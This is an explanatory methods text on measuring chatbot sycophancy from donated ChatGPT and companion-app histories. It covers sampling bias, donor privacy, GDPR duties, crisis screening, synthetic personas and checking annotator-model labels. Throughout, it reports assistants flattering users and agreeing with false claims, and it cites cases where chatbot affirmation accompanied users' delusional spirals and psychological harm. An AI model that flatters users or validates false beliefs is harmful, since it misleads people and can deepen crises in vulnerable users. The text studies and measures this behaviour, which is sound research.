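| Karnam and colleagues | 100 conversations and 90 days of activity |
| *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* | Weekly use and one month with the account |
| Zhang and colleagues | More than one month and at least three characters |
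| *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* | More than 10 user messages |

The InVivoGPT rule of 100 conversations would remove at least half of the donors in each of the four countries where Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected histories. The median donor across the four countries had 60 conversations, and a quarter had 15 or fewer. Nigeria had the highest median, at 91, while India's was 51. The 10-message rule removes only about the least active tenth of donors.

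A minimum-use rule can also select people according to the behaviour under study. Suppose two people open accounts in the same week, and an update makes the assistant more flattering. One enjoys the flattery and reaches 400 conversations, while the other finds it irritating and stops at 40. A study that requires 100 conversations includes only the person who liked the change. Researchers can limit the problem by accepting everyone's archive and applying the rule only to analyses that need it. They can then report the overall flattery rate with and without the light users.

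Rules about content can have similar effects. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with 553 donated transcripts from Character.AI and Replika, another companion chatbot, and kept 145 after removing very short transcripts and roleplay unconnected to the user's real identity. These included 47 of the 57 Replika transcripts but only 98 of the 496 from Character.AI. The filter suited the study's question about vulnerable users, but the remaining transcripts cover a much narrower part of Character.AI use than of Replika use.

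### People who quit

Donation studies usually recruit current users of the assistant, so they rarely include people who stopped using it. This introduces survivorship bias into the archives.

Suppose 100 people use ChatGPT when an update arrives. Afterwards, 50 of them see flattery in 10% of replies and 50 see it in 30%, for an average of 20%. Of those who see more flattery, 30 dislike the change and stop using ChatGPT. A year later, a researcher who recruits the remaining 70 finds flattery in an average of 15.7% of their replies from just after the update. Their archives are accurate, but they understate the update's effect. If the people who left had been those who saw little flattery, the archives would overstate it.

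The problem of missing donors is worst for the oldest chats. If an archive donated in 2026 includes ChatGPT conversations from 2023, the donor either kept using ChatGPT for three years or returned to it. Those conversations may be a poor guide to how ChatGPT answered the many people who tried it in 2023 and stopped using it.

Some users move only part of their use away from ChatGPT. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 76.5% of the 408 donors used another AI service more than once a month. These donors still count as active ChatGPT users, even if some have switched to another service for the tasks where they were unhappy with ChatGPT.

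Former users can still donate if they kept their accounts. Researchers could recruit them with a general survey that asks about past chatbot use, and compare their last months of use with the same months in current users' archives. Former users will probably donate at a lower rate than current users because they have less reason to export their histories.

### Chats deleted before donation

Donors can also delete chats before they donate. Suppose the bookkeeper has 200 chats of equal length: 180 about work, with flattery in 5% of replies, and 20 about her family, with flattery in 50%. Her overall rate is 9.5%. If she deletes 15 of the family chats before requesting the export, the rate falls to 6.2%.

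Deletion can create a false trend. If a donor deletes her family chats starting with the newest and gets tired after checking the past year, those from 2026 disappear while those from 2024 remain. The model's replies to her then seem to have become less flattering.

Nobody appears to have measured how often donors delete chats before exporting their histories. Researchers can reduce the need for this by letting donors exclude chats in the donation tool after the export. Zhang and colleagues let donors redact sensitive passages, and the system described by Zhao and colleagues lets participants choose platforms, data types and time periods. If the tool records how many chats a donor excluded and from which months, without keeping the text, researchers can see where those gaps are. They still won't know what the excluded chats contained, or what the donor had deleted years earlier for other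 reasons.

### Paid panels

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited through Clickworker, a website where people do small paid tasks, and describe their donors as a convenience sample of digitally literate people willing to share their history for money. Two-thirds were men, and the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. Many were students, and a smaller share had salaried office jobs than in the general adult population, so the researchers expect their data to understate the use of ChatGPT for work. A study of office workers could find a different trend in flattery simply because drafting reports gives a chatbot different opportunities to flatter than answering questions about coursework does.

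Panel members are also unusually likely to use chatbots. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) found that adopters were heavily overrepresented in a Prolific experiment with 500 people in the United States. People who have never used a chatbot have no history to donate, so their absence doesn't bias a study of existing users. But a panel with many enthusiasts may also have too few occasional ChatGPT users. The paper suggests giving low-frequency users more weight, which is possible only if the study recruits some.

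Donors recruited from survey panels may also have chats about their panel work in their archives. Of the 408 donors in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 68.4% had used ChatGPT to help with at least one Prolific study. If a donor pastes in a survey question about her attitudes, a researcher could mistake it for a personal request. Only 1% of submissions involved ChatGPT's help, but 21 people accounted for 64% of these, and their archives could considerably affect a small study. The researchers found these chats by comparing message times with the times of Prolific tasks, and other studies could use the same method to remove them.

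### Samples chosen because of harm

A few studies look for donors who have had bad experiences. In the study of delusional spirals by Moore and colleagues, the 19 participants or their families had reported psychological harm. The researchers recruited them through a support organisation, social media, public announcements, personal referrals and referrals from journalists. They then excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, were not in English or were hard to read by machine. They state that the sample is not representative.

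This is a sensible way to study rare and serious cases, since a random sample of a few hundred users might contain none. It can't show how common such cases are. It also can't show that sycophancy caused the harm, because people who weren't harmed may have received equally sycophantic replies. To test that, researchers need a comparison group. Zhao and colleagues describe a design that uses an independent measure, such as a clinical assessment, to separate cases from controls, and compares the same period of history in both groups.

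Samples of harmed users are a particular problem when researchers look for change within a log. People come forward after a crisis, so the final months of their logs tend to be the worst. Suppose a chatbot's sycophancy rises and falls at random in thousands of accounts, and some users have a crisis while it is high. If researchers collect those users' logs soon afterwards, they will find an upward trend on average, even though the model hasn't changed. Comparing each log with one from an unharmed user over the same dates would show whether sycophancy rose generally.

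### Does donation avoid the observer effect?

People may behave differently when they know researchers are watching, which is called the observer effect. Karnam and colleagues argue that it affects WildChat, whose users knew in advance that others would see their chats. Donors to InVivoGPT had written most of their chats before they heard of the study, so the study could not have influenced what they typed in those chats.

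Messages written after the invitation are weaker evidence of how people ordinarily use a chatbot. An export can take days to arrive, and a donor may be more careful in the meantime. Researchers can record the invitation date and exclude anything written after it. A study that collects a second history from the same people can't fully avoid the problem, because after the first donation they know that researchers may read what they write next.

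WildChat users know they are being recorded as they write, so they can avoid asking embarrassing questions. Donors decide whether to share their chats afterwards, when they can delete the embarrassing ones or refuse to take part. Donated messages are therefore more natural, but the sample may be more selective.

Conversations are longer in InVivoGPT than in WildChat, but this difference doesn't measure the observer effect, because WildChat's users were also on a different website. A better test would compare each donor's messages from the weeks before and after the invitation. If donors wrote fewer personal messages afterwards and similar uninvited users did not, that would suggest that knowing about the study changed the donors' behaviour.

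### What researchers can do about missing donors

The most useful step is to ask everyone a few questions before requesting the archive. In a survey of older adults based on a random sample, Keusch and co-authors (2025) could compare people who donated physical activity data from their smartphones with all respondents. The donors reported better health, fewer limitations and more activity, so the donated data alone would have made older people look fitter than they were.

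Researchers could ask people how often they use the chatbot, whether they discuss personal problems with it and whether they have noticed it becoming more flattering. They could also send a very short version of these questions to people who refuse the main study. Some will refuse that too, and people often misremember how they use a chatbot.

Researchers can use survey answers to weight the donors. In the 1,000-user example, the first study had 10 reliant donors and 270 others. If each reliant donor counts for 10 people and each of the others for 3.33, the weighted average is the correct 12%. But the researcher has to know that 10% of all users are reliant, and providers rarely publish such figures. Weighting donors to match the people who completed the survey is easier, but it corrects only for losses after the survey. The 10 reliant donors must also resemble the 90 reliant users who didn't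 donate. If the most dependent people were the least willing to share their chats, some of the bias would remain after weighting.

Bounds require fewer assumptions. The same study has histories from 28% of users, and on average 10.7% of the replies in a history are flattering. The average across all users would be 3% if the missing users received no flattering replies, and 75% if they received only flattering ones. This range is too wide to be very useful, but a researcher who can defend the assumption that missing users average between 5% and 35% can narrow it to between 6.6% and 28.2%.

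For drift, it helps to calculate how different the people who didn't donate would have to be to cancel out the result. If flattery rose by five points among the 28% who donated, a fall of just under two points among the rest would be enough. A researcher who considers such a fall implausible because the provider gave everyone the same update can give that reason, so that readers can judge the assumption.

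All of these calculations require a count of the people lost. Karnam and colleagues describe their 300 donors in detail, but in their account of recruitment they don't report how many people refused or failed the minimum-use rule. Studies should report how many people received the invitation, answered the first questions, met the rules, consented, requested the export, uploaded a file and remained in the analysis. The numbers between consent and upload are especially useful because they separate people who didn't want to donate from people who tried and couldn't.

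## Protecting donors and the people they write about

A donated chatbot history can contain things the donor has told nobody else, and it usually contains information about other people too. Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect personal data in the messages of the 300 InVivoGPT donors. It found some in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns, though its labels matched human ones only 79% of the time. The most common types included locations (12.9% of turns), family and friends (12.8%) and health (11.7%). The figures for all the types add up to far more than 22%, so either many of these turns contain several types or the figures are shares of something smaller than all turns. In both cases, many of the donated messages describe relatives and friends who never agreed to take part.

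Personal data is spread unevenly across a history. It appeared in about half or more of the conversations about health, mental health, job searches and emails. The share of donors who disclosed something personal also rose, from 60–70% early in the InVivoGPT data to over 90% after the release of GPT-4o. A filter that deleted every message with personal data would therefore affect recent years most. A study that used such a filter could miss an update that made ChatGPT more flattering only when people wrote about themselves.

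### Why a history without names can identify someone

Suppose a filter has removed every name, address and phone number from the bookkeeper's archive. In one chat she mentions living in a spa town with a salt mine. Eight months later she describes opening her own firm in spring 2025. In another chat she asks how to answer her sister, the town's only horse vet.

If the town has 30,000 adults and one in 300 is a bookkeeper, 100 people fit the description. If one in 20 of those bookkeepers opened a firm that spring, five remain, and probably only one of them has a sister who is a vet. No single chat identifies the bookkeeper, so a person checking chats one at a time might approve them all. Her sister is even easier to find, because anyone who knows the town can identify her from her job alone and then read about the sisters' quarrel.

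Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat their histories from four countries as sensitive even after removing names. They contrast these histories with WildChat's conversations, which they describe as single sessions from anonymous users. The histories cover several years and include the donor's age, gender and country. Separating each archive into unconnected chats could make donors harder to identify, but researchers could then no longer follow changes in the same person.

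### Filtering on the donor's device

The earliest protection is to remove information before it leaves the donor's computer, so that a break-in at the university can't expose it. Port, a donation tool that de Schipper helped develop, runs entirely in the donor's browser and extracts only the information the study needs. The four-country study used a script that removed names, email addresses and the account profile before the upload.

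Such filters miss a lot. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge that no automatic method reliably removes mentions of workplaces, life events and other people. In the Utrecht study of students, Port extracted the conversations themselves, so most of the sensitive material remained. A filter may also remove a name from the user's messages but miss a nickname or unusual spelling of it in the assistant's replies.

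Filtering can damage the evidence too. If a script removes "Paris" from a question about the French Revolution, researchers can't restore it, because they never had the original. Placeholders do less damage than deletion. If ChatGPT writes "That's wonderful, Anna!", replacing "Anna" with a marker for a person's name still shows that the reply addressed her by name, which may matter in a study of warmth or flattery. Researchers should also use the same version of the filter throughout recruitment, or record which version processed each archive, because a change in the filter could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the chats.

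### Letting donors review their chats

Port shows donors the extracted conversations in a searchable table, and researchers receive them only after the donor clicks a button to share them. The table lets donors see what they are agreeing to share, which would be difficult with a raw JSON file. A review tool can also let donors remove a conversation they had forgotten.

Few donors can review their whole chat history. InVivoGPT donors averaged about 2,750 turns each, which would take more than seven hours to read at ten seconds per turn. The whole donation process at Utrecht took an hour at most. Donors will instead search for what they remember. A tool could help by suggesting searches for relatives' names, employers and illnesses. Donors may still overlook what would embarrass someone else. The bookkeeper, for example, might remove a chat about her own health but keep the one about her sister's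 divorce.

If donors remove more chats from some months than from others, they can create a false trend, as can chats deleted before the export. The tool should therefore record how many chats each donor removed and from which months.

### Keeping measurements instead of text

Researchers can turn conversations into labels or counts and discard the text, as Cheng and colleagues did. A leak might then reveal that the bookkeeper received praise on 12 June 2025, but not what she had written. This also protects her sister, unless a label refers to the sister.

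Labels can still be sensitive. A record that someone had 40 conversations about depression is information about their health. A model also has to read the text to produce the labels, so the method still exposes the text during processing.

Researchers who keep only the labels also can't correct a faulty measure. Suppose the annotator model counts "Great question!" as praise but misses "You've thought about this so carefully", and the second style becomes more common in 2026. The researchers may then report a decline in flattery that never happened. One compromise is to keep the text until independent researchers have checked the labels, then delete it.

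### Storage, access and deletion

Encryption makes a stolen disk or backup unreadable without the key. It has little effect on the analysis, apart from some inconvenience and the risk of losing the key. It doesn't stop a team member who has the key from copying a file or recognising a donor.

Access rules reduce the number of people who could do that. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper about the 36 undergraduates described earlier, reports that the team kept the histories in a cloud environment that met US health-privacy rules and required two-factor authentication for analysis. But when a university studies its own students, a research assistant may know some of the donors. Strict access also means fewer people can find mistakes in the analysis.

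An institution can demand the data even when encryption and access rules protect it. Student chats may contain evidence of cheating, so Utrecht University promised donors in a signed document that it would never compel the researchers to hand over data for fraud or plagiarism cases. This addresses the threat most likely to worry students, but a court could still order the data to be disclosed.

Deletion limits how long the data can leak. Karnam and colleagues plan to delete InVivoGPT within three years of completing the project, so the deadline will move if the project overruns. Deletion won't recover copies that someone has already taken. It also prevents later re-analysis of the text, though researchers can reduce this loss by keeping monthly totals and the code that produced them.

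### AI-Wrapped

Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Wrapped*, combined several of these protections and gave donors something in return. Their website at the MIT Media Lab produced a personal report on each donor's chatbot use in 2025, modelled on the yearly summaries from the music service Spotify. The process had six steps:

1. The participant exported her history from ChatGPT, Claude or both and uploaded it.
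2. Software replaced the names of people, places and organisations, as well as email addresses and phone numbers, with placeholders.
3. She could review the history and delete any part before the analysis.
4. The program kept only her own messages from 2025. It removed code, dropped messages under 10 characters and shortened those over 400.
5. A GPT-5 model read the remaining text and wrote a profile. If the history was too long, the model worked through it in parts and then combined the results.
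6. The researchers kept the profile but not the conversations.

The fifth step took place under a zero-retention agreement, so OpenAI did not keep the text after processing it. The name filter used a small English-language model, so it probably worked less well on other languages. It also didn't target phrases such as "my sister the vet".

Fang and colleagues recruited adults in the United States through social media, and 82 completed the process between 23 December 2025 and 1 February 2026. These 82 people contributed 48,495 conversations, an average of 591 each, with an average of 3,555 messages per person. Sixteen had more than 1,000 conversations and eleven had fewer than 100. In the group, 61% were male, 72% were under 35, and about two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree.

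Each participant's report contained usage statistics, five main topics, notable memories, an AI personality, three "red flags" and three "green flags" about their habits, and a description of how they treated the assistant. Fang and colleagues then grouped similar findings across participants. Existential or emotional themes were among the main topics for 75.6% of participants, and 73.2% had a red flag for relying too much on AI to manage their emotional or professional lives.

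The second figure doesn't show that 73.2% of participants had a problem, because the model was instructed to list three red flags for everyone. It was also instructed to be "slightly ruthless" and to avoid highlighting very shameful experiences. Those instructions may suit an entertaining report, but the same output was used as research data, so the data may exaggerate minor faults and leave out some of the most serious disclosures.

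The data can't show whether the assistants changed, because the model never received their replies and each profile summarised a whole year. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about change over time. Without the text, they can't divide the year into months.

Participants called the reports accurate and said they felt "seen", and several were surprised by how much they had told a chatbot. Some wanted tools to help them change their habits. Reading the report could change how people use the assistant, so studies that collect a second history should give donors the report after the last collection.

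People still hesitated to share their chats because they worried about being judged. Zero retention and name removal make leaks less likely, but someone is still evaluating the donor's behaviour, and a list of red flags may make that more obvious. The most worried people probably never uploaded anything, so the 82 participants can't show how common the fear was.

The project's public description may not have addressed the fear of judgement either. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Wrapped 2025*, conversation data "is de-identified before analysis and is not stored". The page doesn't mention that the researchers keep the profile or that an OpenAI model reads the text. Someone who fears judgement may care more about the profile than about the original messages.

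### Sending chats to a commercial model

Most donation studies label conversations with a commercial model because people can't label hundreds of thousands of turns by hand. Using a model also means that fewer people read the donors' messages. Karnam and colleagues argue that using GPT-4o disclosed nothing new to OpenAI, because donors had already given it these conversations. They ran the model in OpenAI's education workspace, where the company doesn't use the data to improve its models.

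But the bookkeeper gave her chats to OpenAI through her own account, where she can delete them. If she deletes a chat after donating it, the researchers still have their copy, and OpenAI may too if it keeps text from the researchers' account. The argument also fails when the companies differ. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sent ChatGPT conversations to OpenAI and also to a Google model, which helped sort them by topic. AI-Wrapped accepted Claude histories and analysed them with an OpenAI model. Contract terms can stop a company from training on the text, but the company still receives it.

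Consent forms should name each company that will receive the text. Karnam and colleagues write that they don't share the data with third parties, although they used GPT-4o to label it. This may be legally correct, because the GDPR doesn't count a company that processes data on the researchers' instructions as a third party. But a donor could easily take it to mean that no company receives the text.

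Researchers can avoid the transfer by running an open-weight model on their own computers. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used one such model, Llama 3.3, to summarise donated histories. Running a model locally requires suitable hardware, and a smaller model may make more mistakes, so this approach is most worthwhile for the most sensitive conversations.

### Unlinked records and the right to withdraw

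The consent form in the student study promised a right to withdraw at any time, but it also said that the researchers couldn't delete a donated history on request because they kept no link between students and their data. In practice, students could withdraw their data only before donating it.

Unlinking chats from their donors leaves no list matching the two that someone could steal or demand, which is valuable when the chats could reveal cheating. But a donor who has second thoughts can't withdraw her chats, and the text may still identify her. Ammari and colleagues' dataset groups chats by user ID, so anyone who recognises one chat can find the rest of that student's history.

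Unlinking donors from their chats also requires care with payment records. The researchers stored students' email addresses separately from the chats and, after paying each student, replaced the address with a one-way hash, a scrambled code. A hash can't simply be reversed, but someone with a list of university addresses may be able to scramble them all in the same way and look for matches, so keeping the hashes apart from the chats is essential.

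A random withdrawal code avoids much of the conflict between letting donors withdraw and keeping no list of who they are. The donation site shows a donor a code and stores it with her archive, but not with her name. If she sends the code later, the researchers can delete the archive without having kept a list of donors. She can also use the code to connect a second donation to the first. People lose codes, so the site should offer to save the code as a file.

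Even when a donor has a withdrawal code, researchers can remove the archive from future analyses but can't remove its influence from an average they have already published. The consent form should give the date after which this limit applies.

### Linking donations to other records

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* reports a study that asked ChatGPT donors for their Prolific records to compare with their chats. The invitation didn't explain why these people had been selected, and the new consent form didn't mention the ChatGPT histories. The form stated that the team "may also use a coded identifier to connect your responses to prior research records". The university's ethics board approved the study.

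Linking the records revealed who had used ChatGPT during paid studies, which neither set of records could show alone. The researchers confirmed 61 submissions in which people had used it despite instructions not to. If identified, these workers might lose access to paid work.

General wording has a good scientific justification. People who had broken the rules would have had a strong reason to refuse an explicit request, and the study might then have underestimated AI use. The donors had also agreed to some form of linkage, and the results describe groups. But a donor might take "prior research records" to mean old survey answers, and agreeing to share chats in winter and a list of tasks in summer is different from agreeing to let someone compare them.

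Researchers could describe the possible comparison when people first donate, before many have a reason to avoid it. They could also collect both records, explain that they plan to link them, and let people withdraw before the analysis. The second option would show how many people object, but those who withdraw may be the people the study most needs.

### Open release and controlled access

Other researchers have to trust the labels unless they can examine the conversations themselves. But once the conversations are public, nobody can take back the copies people have downloaded, even if a donor turns out to be identifiable.

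| What the researchers release | What others can do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations, with names removed | Check every label and apply new measures | Someone identifies a donor from a copy that nobody can withdraw |
| Labels for each conversation | Recalculate trends in those labels | A label reveals something sensitive about a recognisable person |
| Conversations to approved applicants | Check labels and apply new measures | An applicant breaks the rules, or the university refuses useful critics |
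| Summary tables | Compare totals | A very small group reveals information about one person |

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella considered publishing the conversations, as WildChat did, but decided against it because their donors had agreed to research use, not publication. Instead, they release labels for each conversation, along with its month and the donor's age, gender and country. Academic researchers can apply for part of the text under an agreement that bans commercial use, redistribution and attempts to identify donors. Anyone can use the labels to recalculate the trends in topics or languages, but counting praise requires applying for the text.

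Ammari and colleagues plan to release their full dataset after further manual and automated checks. Their consent form referred to sharing de-identified data "in aggregated form", which students could reasonably take to mean totals. Researchers who want to release individual conversations should ask for that permission specifically.

Quoting a chat in a paper also releases part of it. Ammari and colleagues quote students' own words after removing details such as locations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paraphrase their examples and remove exact ages, amounts and the names of drugs and places. Paraphrasing is safer, but in a study of flattery the exact wording may be the evidence. Researchers can often paraphrase the user's message and quote a generic sentence from the chatbot's reply.

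### When a history reveals suicidal intent

A researcher may open an archive and find that the donor has described a plan to kill herself. The researcher has good reason to contact her, because she may be in danger and nobody else may know. But the message may be two years old. InVivoGPT histories covered 714 days on average, so if chats were evenly spread, only about 4% would come from the last 30 days. Unexpected contact could frighten someone who has recovered, and calling the police could make a crisis worse and might also break a promise of confidentiality.

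If an automatic screening model wrongly flagged one conversation in 1,000, it would produce about 138 false alarms in InVivoGPT. But if nobody screens the archives, an urgent message may remain unread for months. If the researchers have unlinked the records from donors' identities, they can't contact the donor.

Before recruiting anyone, a team should agree with an ethics board and a clinician on how to respond to signs that a donor may be in crisis. It could give every donor details of crisis services and, as soon as an archive arrives, screen only the messages from the last two weeks. A trained person would check each warning from the screening and contact the donor through the recruitment site if necessary. This requires a temporary link between the donor and the file, which the team could delete after the screening.

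The consent form must describe this plan. If the team won't monitor the chats, the form should make clear that donating is not a way to get help. Some people will delete messages about suicide when they learn that someone may contact them, so the archives will contain fewer records of crises. That loss is preferable to letting donors be wrong about whether anyone will respond.

### Duties under the GDPR

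The GDPR's special categories of personal data include health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation. Article 9 forbids processing such data unless an exception applies. The law covers a university in the EU even when its donors live elsewhere. Replacing names with codes doesn't normally exempt a history from the law, because the data remains personal if someone could reasonably identify the donor.

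Researchers who collect chatbot histories in the EU have several duties:

- They need a legal basis under Article 6 and a separate exception under Article 9. Explicit consent can provide both. Another exception covers scientific research, but it depends on EU or national law and requires safeguards.
- They may collect only what the research question requires, and keep it in identifiable form only as long as the research needs it.
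- They must assess the risks beforehand if they will process special-category data on a large scale.
- They need a contract with any company that processes the text for them, and must meet further conditions if the data leaves the EU.
- If they rely on consent, they must make it as easy to withdraw as it was to give.

A donor can consent to the use of her own medical details, but not her sister's. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, which should cover the donor when she asks ChatGPT about her sister at home, but not a university that later analyses the chat. To use the sister's health data, researchers will usually have to rely on the GDPR's research exception. Its conditions vary between countries, so researchers should consult their data protection officer before promising donors anything.

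Article 14 normally requires an organisation to inform people when it gets their data from someone else. Researchers could not contact everyone 300 donors mention, and trying to trace these people would invade their privacy further. The law allows an exemption when informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, particularly in research, but the researchers must still protect those people's interests. They can publish a notice about the study, remove details about these people early and leave them out of the analysis.

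The GDPR also affects unlinked records. Researchers don't have to keep a donor's identity just to answer requests about her data. If she supplies information that lets them find her records, such as a withdrawal code, her rights of access and erasure can apply again. The right to erasure doesn't apply where deleting the data would seriously impair the research, but removing one archive from several hundred would rarely do that.

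### Synthetic personas built from donated histories

Some researchers turn donated histories into synthetic personas, simulated users that can talk to a model in place of the donors. Min and colleagues built 1,584 personas from 22 donors to test how an assistant with memory responds to mental health crises. Their pipeline sorted each donor's chats by topic, extracted facts about the donor and combined related facts into stages of the donor's life. It also copied the donor's speech patterns. The researchers varied tone and knowledge of health to produce 72 personas from each donor.

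This method lets researchers test dangerous situations without putting anyone through a crisis, and share personas without sharing the original chats. But a useful persona has to resemble a real person. In a blind check on a separate group of five users, reviewers judged that 87.9% of simulated messages fit the persona, compared with 88.0% of real ones. Min and colleagues warn that personas may preserve recognisable parts of donors' experiences, and that the histories themselves may still identify people after names are removed.

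Invented details add another risk. The researchers inserted scripted episodes of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety into the simulated conversations, and reviewers judged only 83.6% of a sample of extracted facts to be faithful to the chats. Someone who recognised the bookkeeper in a released persona might believe that she had been through a scripted crisis, or might believe one of the model's mistakes.

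Before releasing personas, researchers can remove rare facts and replace jobs, places and family details. With the donor's permission, they can then ask people who know the donor whether they recognise the donor in the persona. Mixing details from several donors gives more protection, but the persona no longer follows one person's history. Researchers studying change over time may do better to keep the realistic personas under the same access rules as the donated chats.

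## Turning transcripts into measures of behaviour

To find out whether an assistant became more flattering, researchers have to turn its replies into numbers, such as the monthly share of replies to each donor that contain flattery. They define the behaviour, decide what to count, write labelling rules and have an annotator model apply them. Then they compare the annotator model's labels with human labels and average the results across donors. A mistake at any step can create a trend that isn't in the replies or hide one that is.

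### Defining the behaviour

An assistant can agree without praise ("Yes, that's right") or praise someone while disagreeing ("A thoughtful argument, but the figures are wrong"), so *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 give each conversation two ratings on a nine-point scale, one for flattery and one for agreement. If an update removed "Great question!" from ChatGPT's replies but left it just as ready to agree, a combined score would not show which of the two had changed.

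Agreement with a false claim is harder to define. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) splits sycophancy into three conditions: a cue from the user, a shift in the reply towards the user, and a resulting lapse in accuracy or reasoning. Three people labelled 48 interactions for each condition. Agreement between them, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.72 for the lapse, 0.64 for the shift and 0.46 for the cue. These figures are rough because the sample is so small, but they suggest people can disagree even about whether the user was looking for approval.

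To detect a shift, researchers need a second reply for comparison. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) first asked each model to comment on a post as if a stranger had written it, then compared that judgement with the reply to the user. It counted only changes of stance, not style. A donated archive contains only the reply the donor received, so researchers can count how often the assistant agreed with false claims, but they can't tell whether the assistant would have corrected the same claims from someone else.

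### Choosing what to count

The natural unit for measuring flattery is one visible reply. Some studies label whole conversations instead, and the rule for combining messages affects the trend. Karnam and colleagues labelled a conversation positive if the user followed ChatGPT's suggestion in at least one turn. Under such a rule, longer conversations are more likely to be labelled positive. If 10% of replies are flattering and occur independently, 27% of conversations with three replies contain flattery, compared with 65% of those with ten. The measure would rise as conversations got longer, even if the replies didn't change.

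The rule also makes false alarms more common as conversations get longer. If no reply contains flattery but the annotator model wrongly flags 5% of replies, it will flag 14% of three-reply conversations and 40% of ten-reply ones.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella labelled each user message as asking, doing or expressing, and gave each conversation its most common label. This keeps the measure from rising automatically as conversations get longer, but a conversation with nineteen tax questions and one message about a bereavement counts only as asking. Labelling every reply and reporting the share of replies with each label avoids both problems.

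### Writing the codebook

A codebook is a written set of labelling rules, with a definition and examples for each behaviour. Moore and colleagues started with 53 behaviours and ended with 28. In each of three rounds, they labelled messages themselves, compared their labels with the model's, and rewrote the rules where the two differed. Each entry in their codebook has up to 12 examples, with reasons why they fit or don't fit.

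Their entry for positive affirmation includes emotional reassurance as well as explicit praise and encouragement, so "It makes sense that you're upset" would count. That suits a study of how chatbots affirm people in distress, but a study of flattery needs a narrower rule. Moore and colleagues consistently exclude text that the assistant drafts for someone else, which is useful because otherwise a letter in which the bookkeeper thanks a client for his "brilliant work" would count as flattery of the bookkeeper.

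A codebook for the two behaviours could begin like this:

| | Flattery | Agreement with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Include | Praise for the user, her question, her ideas or her work | Replies that confirm, or build on, a checkable claim by the user that was false at the time |
| Exclude | Plain agreement, thanks, praise for other people, text drafted for someone else | Opinions, fiction, hypothetical cases, claims the assistant only repeats |
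| Fits | "You've thought about this so carefully." | She writes that she can throw away old invoices after a year, and the reply begins "Exactly." |
| Doesn't fit | "Let me know if you'd like any changes." | "Many people believe that, but the law requires longer." |

Researchers should draw their examples from every period in the archives, so that the codebook also covers newer kinds of praise.

### Labelling with a model

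The annotator model receives the codebook entry, the message to label and usually some earlier messages for context. Moore and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the three preceding messages and asked it for a reason, exact quotations supporting the label, and a score from 0 to 10. The quotations let a person check a label without rereading the whole exchange.

Moore and colleagues counted a score of 7 or more as a match for most behaviours, but required a 9 for others, including those that concerned harm, to reduce false alarms. A higher cutoff also misses more real cases, so researchers should choose the cutoff before they see the trend and use the same one for every period.

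Moore and colleagues ran their model at its default temperature of 1, whereas *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* used 0. A temperature of 0 makes repeated runs more alike, but it doesn't make the labels more accurate, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

### Checking the labels against people

People then label a sample without seeing the model's answers. Taking their labels as correct, researchers can calculate three figures for flattery:

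- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of flattering replies that the model finds.
- Specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves unmarked.
- Precision is the share of replies it marks as flattering that really are.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 replies as flattering and agree on 90. If each had picked 10 replies at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Kappa divides the 8 agreements above chance by the 18 that were possible, (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), which gives 0.44. So 90% agreement can be mediocre when the behaviour is rare.

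| Study | Hand-labelled sample | Agreement between people | Model compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnam and colleagues | 50 conversations (262 turns) | Kappa 0.71 to 0.97, depending on the label | Accuracy 70% to 83% |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 194 conversations | One person labelled them | For asking, doing and expressing: kappa 0.55, accuracy 81% |
| Moore and colleagues | 560 messages | Kappa 0.61 | Kappa 0.57, accuracy 78% |
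| *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* | 100 survey tasks (362 exchanges) | One person labelled them | Kappa 0.76 for whether ChatGPT contributed to a task |

Karnam and colleagues conclude that people found the labelling almost as hard as GPT-4o did, because their two human annotators' agreement was close to the model's accuracy. But they measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance, and accuracy doesn't, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The difference between the annotators and GPT-4o is clearest for humanlike language in ChatGPT's replies, such as "I am glad". The annotators hardly ever disagreed about it (kappa 0.97), while GPT-4o was wrong 17% of the time, making mistakes that people didn't.

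An accuracy of 83% limits how far labelling errors can distort a trend. If 17% of labels are wrong, the measured rate can be at most 17 percentage points too high or too low. Errors alone could therefore create a change of up to 34 points, but only if every early error was a missed case and every late error was a false alarm. Karnam and colleagues report that humanlike language rose from 30% to around 60%. Labelling errors are unlikely to account for that entire rise, though they could easily account for a rise of five points.

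In the four-country study, the "expressing" label had a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.35. The model correctly labelled most of the conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves, but about two in three of its positive labels were wrong. Many of the wrongly labelled conversations mixed a personal story with a practical request. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat the measured shares as upper bounds, which is reasonable when false positives outnumber missed cases. Kappa ranged from 0.44 in Nigeria to 0.72 in Brazil, so differences between countries need more caution than the pooled figure suggests.

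The choice of validation sample can make a model look better than it is. For each behaviour, Moore and colleagues checked ten messages that the model had flagged and ten chosen at random. Recall was 0.96 over all 560 messages but 0.76 in the random half. The flagged messages raised the overall figure because they contained few cases that the model had missed. The random half gives the better estimate of recall, but it contained only 25 real cases across all 28 behaviours.

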